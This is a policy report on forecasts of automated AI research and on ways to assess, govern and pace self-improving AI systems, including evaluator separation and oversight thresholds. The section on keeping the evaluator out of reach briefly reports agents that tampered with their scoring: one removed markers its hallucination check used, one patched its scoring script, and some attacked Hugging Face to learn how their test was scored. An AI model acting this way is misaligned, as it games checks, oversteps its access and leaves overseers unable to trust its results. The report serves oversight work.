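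Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a different objection. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that AI research may become automated soon, but doubt that the resulting systems would quickly master other fields, because those fields lack the data. METR's assessment provides no evidence on that step, which is just another milestone in the AI Futures Project's model. Participants in CSET's workshop had disagreed about the same step a year earlier.

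Other people revised their views at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. These people were largely reacting to one assessment of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

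### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
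|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
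| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd predicted more progress on the two benchmarks than most forecasters did, but his predictions were still much too low. The mathematics forecast, from a December 2024 survey, was wrong by almost 28 years, so surveying many experts does not guarantee accuracy.

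Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Public predictions by famous people have a quite different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by August 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the other four, the forecaster expected too much too soon, for example that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. The two sets of results are compatible, since the Ledger picks the most prominent claims and Todd mostly scored panels and surveys. Todd suggests reading a company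 leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Applying the same crude one-to-three multiplier to OpenAI's target, counting from September 2026, gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031.

*AI 2027* has done well by comparison. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July, and by August the group put it at 70–90%. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published them in advance, and Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

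### From benchmarks to a feedback loop

Todd's results are a good reason to doubt forecasts that progress will soon slow down just because it usually does, but they give less support to any particular date for a superhuman AI researcher. Most of the questions covered the same 18 months, and many of the misses share one explanation, that the faster trend continued. Someone who had only extended that trend would have scored well without knowing anything about feedback loops.

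The most important forecasts here are about whether the trend in AI progress will change. An intelligence explosion would push progress above the recent trend, while a shortage of compute or good research judgement would slow it below that trend. Both outcomes are consistent with benchmark forecasts having been accurate so far. Forecasters have also been right to expect little effect on GDP and employment up to now, which suggests that predicting test scores and predicting their consequences are partly separate skills.

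AI forecasters may not solve this. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of questions. These include conditional questions, such as when AI research will be automated if companies go as fast as they can. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast of that date to argue for an urgent pause. If they persuade enough people, companies will not go as fast as they can, and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

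## Assessing a system that keeps changing

Forecasts for automated AI research range from 2027 to well into the 2030s, so developers need assessment methods that work whether AI systems change slowly or quickly. They can decide in advance which changes call for a new assessment, keep the safety case up to date, seek approval for the update procedure rather than for each version, and keep the tests where the system can't access them. Developers can combine all four, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

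### When to assess again

The simplest rule is to reassess a system after a set amount of change. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for an assessment at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

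A rule that ties assessments to progress rather than to fixed dates requires them more often as progress speeds up. If training efficiency triples every year and computing power stays the same, a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. At twice that pace it takes under eight months, and at ten times the pace about six and a half weeks. The next assessment would then be due before the end of a nine-week review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's February report.

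However, compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A small amount of fine-tuning on insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour broadly, and stored memories alone weakened a coding agent's refusals. A sensible list of triggers for reassessment would therefore also include new tools, new permissions, persistent memory and any large change in the results of quick automated tests.

Anthropic set conditions for reusing its analysis of Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.1 met them and two other models did not, which shows that a trigger can distinguish between successors. It doesn't show how often a trigger would miss a dangerous change. To measure that, a developer would have to run full assessments on versions that triggered nothing.

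### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case that changes with the evidence has to include which observation would overturn each claim. One claim in CodeBot's safety case is that it gives only limited help with hacking. The developer could set a maximum test score for that claim and automatically withdraw it, along with everything that depends on it, if CodeBot scores higher.

Britain has required something similar of offshore oil and gas operators since the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators must revise the safety case before material changes and review it thoroughly at least every five years. But a safety case doesn't guarantee safety. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in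 2009 found the document full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

It is easy to make the same assumption about a model that has been in use for months without trouble. Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing the AI industry has to a regularly revised safety case. Outside readers can improve them, as METR did when it exposed the weakness of the staff survey behind the February report.

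### Approving the update process

A regulator or a company's own safety board could also approve the procedure that produces new versions. The approval would list the parts of the system that may change, the data that may be used to change them, the tests each version must pass and how to undo a bad update. Versions that stay within those limits would need no further approval.

The experiments with ReSI's fixed gate and Gao and colleagues' statistical gate support this, but both gates checked properties that the researchers could score. Nobody has yet shown that such a gate works for honesty, or for how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved. The calculation for clean test runs also showed that the number of tests must grow as updates accumulate.

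### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The evidence is better for separating the evaluator from the system. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that its hallucination check relied on. AIDE² patched the script that produced its private scores, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored.

*当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, proposes four "gates" for self-improving AI. They limit the system's authority to change itself, restrict its access to key resources, divide up the stages of research so that no system controls the whole loop, and require a person to approve any major change before deployment. The article pairs the gates with five tiers of oversight. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra restrictions, while a system that does most of the research would need a special licence and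 continuous audits.

In practice, separation means that the evaluator runs on separate computers with separate credentials, that testers select the tests after the version is final, and that the agent can't edit the logs. Using another developer's model as the grader would also reduce shared blind spots. None of these measures helps if the model detects that it is being tested.

People have to approve changes to the evaluator, and they can judge those changes only as well as they understand them. Conitzer compares them with a judge deciding on bail who is shown an opaque program's high-risk label for the defendant. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, staff will find it even harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that its successor is safe.

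### A year of updates to one model

Suppose CodeBot's developer adopts all of these methods in January and retrains the model every week on users' reactions. The developer can release a weekly version automatically if it refuses at least 98% of harmful requests and codes no worse than the January version. People must do a full assessment if CodeBot gains a new component, if it solves five more of 40 hacking challenges than it did at the last full assessment, or if six months have passed since then. The safety case assumes that CodeBot solves fewer than 20 of the challenges.

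| Month | What happens | What the rules require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | CodeBot refuses 99% of harmful requests and solves 10 challenges | Full assessment | Approval of this version and of the weekly procedure |
| March | One weekly version refuses only 97.6% | Automatic rejection | Customers keep the previous week's version |
| April | Developers add lasting memory; CodeBot solves 11 challenges | Full assessment, because the component is new | With three months of realistic memories, refusals fall to 70%, so the launch waits for a fix |
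| July | CodeBot solves 16 challenges | Full assessment, because of the rise of five | Approval, with hacking tests now run every week |
| September | A new version solves 21 challenges | The claim of inability no longer holds | Updates stop for eight weeks while developers build a case based on filters and monitoring |
| November | CodeBot starts to help build CodeBot 2 | The weekly procedure doesn't cover successors | CodeBot may write training code, but not the tests that CodeBot 2 must pass |

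A single approval in January would have covered none of the later events. Testers find the problem in April only because they fill the agent's memory first, and the agent would have passed with an empty one. The longest delay comes in September, and the developer could have shortened it by starting work on the new safety case in July, when CodeBot was four challenges short of the limit.

The rules would still miss a harm that nobody had written a test for. Also, if the version that stays in service during September solves 19 challenges, it is within the limit but hardly safer than the version that failed.

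### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

European law already distinguishes changes that need a new assessment from those that don't. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. They must do so again after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the original assessment, or a change to the system's intended purpose.

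The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If CodeBot were a high-risk system, its weekly retraining could qualify for this exception, but its new memory probably could not.

There is little experience with these rules. The main high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in 2026 Parliament and the member states backed delaying the obligations until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

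AI research is not among the listed high-risk uses, so the exception doesn't apply to the agents that build frontier models. General-purpose models have separate rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold, like others based on compute, can miss a much smaller modification that removes a model's refusals.

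### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration has gone further in approving changes ahead of time. In December 2022, Congress allowed it to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to describe the modifications they plan, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a test set not used for training. Extending the program to brain tumours would change its intended use and require a new application.

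The plans show that a regulator and an industry can agree on limits for future versions. Showing that patients are better off than under repeated approvals would still require comparing devices with and without plans over several years.

### Why research is harder to plan for

Both systems work best when the developer can list the changes, measure their effects and keep the purpose fixed. Stroke software meets these conditions. A stroke looks much the same to a doctor on any scanner, and doctors can eventually establish which patients had one.

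An AI research agent is meant to find changes that nobody has listed, so a company can hardly describe them precisely enough in advance to put them in a plan. The agent's purpose can also change, because a more capable general-purpose model can do things that its predecessor could not. Medical regulators act mainly before a product reaches patients, but a research agent can affect its successors, or break into another company, without ever reaching the market.

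A change plan for research could still limit what the agent can use and access. It might cap the computing power used in each experiment, list the models the agent may train, bar it from the evaluator, and require a halt once a new model exceeds the old one by a set margin. Like the sandbox around CodeBot, these limits can hold for every future version, but a discovery made within them could be unsafe.

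### What the companies' thresholds trigger

The leading AI companies' policies come closer to covering autonomous AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) noted that researchers, governments and the leading companies had acknowledged the risks of such research, and that many developers had published safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 each include a threshold for autonomous AI research.

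| Company | Threshold for automated research | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
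| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security, and a safety case for large-scale internal use as well as release |
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause | Further analysis of risks and safeguards in its risk reports, with no automatic halt |

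The same speedup can cross one company's threshold but not another's. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, might count as "substantially" faster for Google DeepMind, and is far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" definition.

Thresholds based on speed also give late warning. If OpenAI's pace rose to five times its 2024 rate, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate in the three months it needed to confirm that the change had lasted. OpenAI's other indicator, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had a test that could recognise such an agent.

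Crossing a capability threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The February 2026 version dropped that promise and relies more on published reports and outside review. OpenAI has kept its commitment to halt at a set capability level, but it decides for itself whether a model has reached that level.

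Outside the companies, there is no agreement on where to set thresholds. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, was set up to find usable ones. According to its description, nobody agrees on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

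Conitzer met the same difficulty in October 2026, at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI. His working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others' conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. Conitzer thinks the lists differed because people were picturing different outcomes, from a better version of today's AI to a system whose reasoning no human could follow.

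### Gaps in reporting on internal use

Regulators need information to apply any threshold, but Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely behind closed doors. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

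California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law requires a detailed public report when a developer makes a new model available to others, but not for a model that stays inside the company. Developers don't have to include in the summaries how much research AI does, how fast the models are improving, or how much of the agents' work anyone checks.

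New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It has the same gap, because companies file incident reports only after something has gone wrong. A company whose research agents went from doing 26% of the work to 80% without an incident would not have to file an incident report.

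The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is stricter about change. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and to update their report to the EU's AI Office when the report's reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. But the code builds on obligations that apply to models on the European market, and a recital of the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a research agent it never sells, even if the agent helped build all of its products.

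### Proposals for reporting and outside evaluation

Chan and colleagues would start with standard reports to governments and independent auditors. These would cover the indicators of automation already discussed, how a company decides to extend a model's internal use, which important research decisions involve AI, and what incidents have occurred. CSET's workshop report also favours carefully designed transparency measures, because existing benchmarks can't measure how far automation has gone.

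With reports alone, the company would still be assessing itself. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment, the stage at which OpenAI's unreleased prototype went unnoticed. Auditors could also work inside companies full-time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at American power plants. Other options include isolated networks for some automated research, procedures for pausing particular workloads in data centres, and a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

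The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its technical primer that faster research could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It wants to agree on good practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them, and that practice could later become a formal standard. This approach is probably quicker than legislation and easier to revise, but it depends on every important developer choosing to take part.

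In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for binding rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The commentary adds that most of what OpenAI's regime needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments, does not exist yet.

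Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for risks including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes other parts of the plan. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

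### A wait before a new model does research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The proposal includes a speed limit, under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, and opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

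Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Michael Parekh's newsletter on the plan (2026) notes.

A wait before each new AI system delays progress less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such a wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

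The statistician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay progress by at most 84 days.

Waiting also gives assessors time to examine a model before it can influence its successor. METR's nine-week review would just about fit into a wait of 60 to 90 days, but not into one of 14. The longer wait could therefore be useful even if it barely delayed superintelligence, provided that outsiders got access on the first day and the company had to act on what they found.

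The rule would also need to define a "much stronger" model. If it compared each model only with the previous one, a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this, just as ReSI compares every version with the original.

### Cost, delay and who writes the rules

Every method here uses staff, computing power and time. In the CodeBot example, an eight-week stop means missing eight weekly updates, or about 270 at the five-hour pace of Cursor's Composer. Chan and colleagues would therefore reserve the strictest reporting and audits for companies that are at the frontier of automated research or have passed some meaningful level of ability in it.

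Delay also postpones benefits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists faster growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, and warns against slowing AI lightly. It proposes preparing "if-then" rules that apply only if companies substantially automate AI research and this creates serious risks. This approach avoids most of the delay if the risks never appear, but it requires a reliable way to tell when the conditions are met, and thresholds for speed tend to show this late.

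Another objection concerns who proposes the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that freeze the leading companies' order would benefit whoever is ahead. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect a 14-day wait to cost the company much.

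Under Amodei's plan, states could set stricter rules than the federal government, and a company that complied with the rules could still be liable for harm. An incumbent might prefer to avoid both terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them but criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence to set an example. Governments can also abuse such rules. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cautions against overly broad regulatory power.

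### Rivals who do not wait

Companies often say that waiting is pointless if a competitor, or another country, carries on. Conitzer tests this argument with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage d to both players. (Conitzer calls the damage r, which has nothing to do with returns to research effort.)

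Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes do twice as much harm as one. Starting then changes a player's result by 1 − d, whatever the other player does. If d is below 1, each player does better by starting. But when both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is worse than if neither had started when d is above ½.

Now suppose self-improving AI is either safe for everyone or disastrous for everyone, so a second process adds no further damage. The table gives one player's result in each case.

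| Damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, adds up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| ¾, adds up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1½, adds up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1½, shared | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the damage is ¼, both players start and are better off for it. If it is ¾, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by starting but both would prefer that neither did. If it is 1½, even a selfish player has no reason to start, because the damage to that player alone exceeds the benefit.

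The last row comes closest to what companies say. Joining in improves a player's result from −1.5 to −0.5 if the rival has already started, but staying out is better if the rival has not. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well light some too, although neither would if they lived there alone. Both could end up lighting candles out of habit if they had always used small, harmless ones and the shops now sold only large ones.

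The type of game determines what an agreement has to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs penalties. In the shared-danger game, neither side wants to start first, so reliable evidence that the other is waiting could be enough. Chan and colleagues propose developing ways to verify compliance, which would help in both games.

The game leaves out a lot. Real companies don't face a single button, and they can reduce the damage through better safeguards, which is Amodei's main argument for pacing instead of stopping. If safeguards reduced d from ¾ to ¼, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. But a company controls only its own safeguards. If both players start, and one's process does damage of ¼ while the other's still does ¾, each player gets 1 − ¼ − ¾ = 0.

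The players also affect each other in ways the game doesn't model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This weakens the case against waiting, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. A domestic rule would also bind every American company, so none would have to wait alone.
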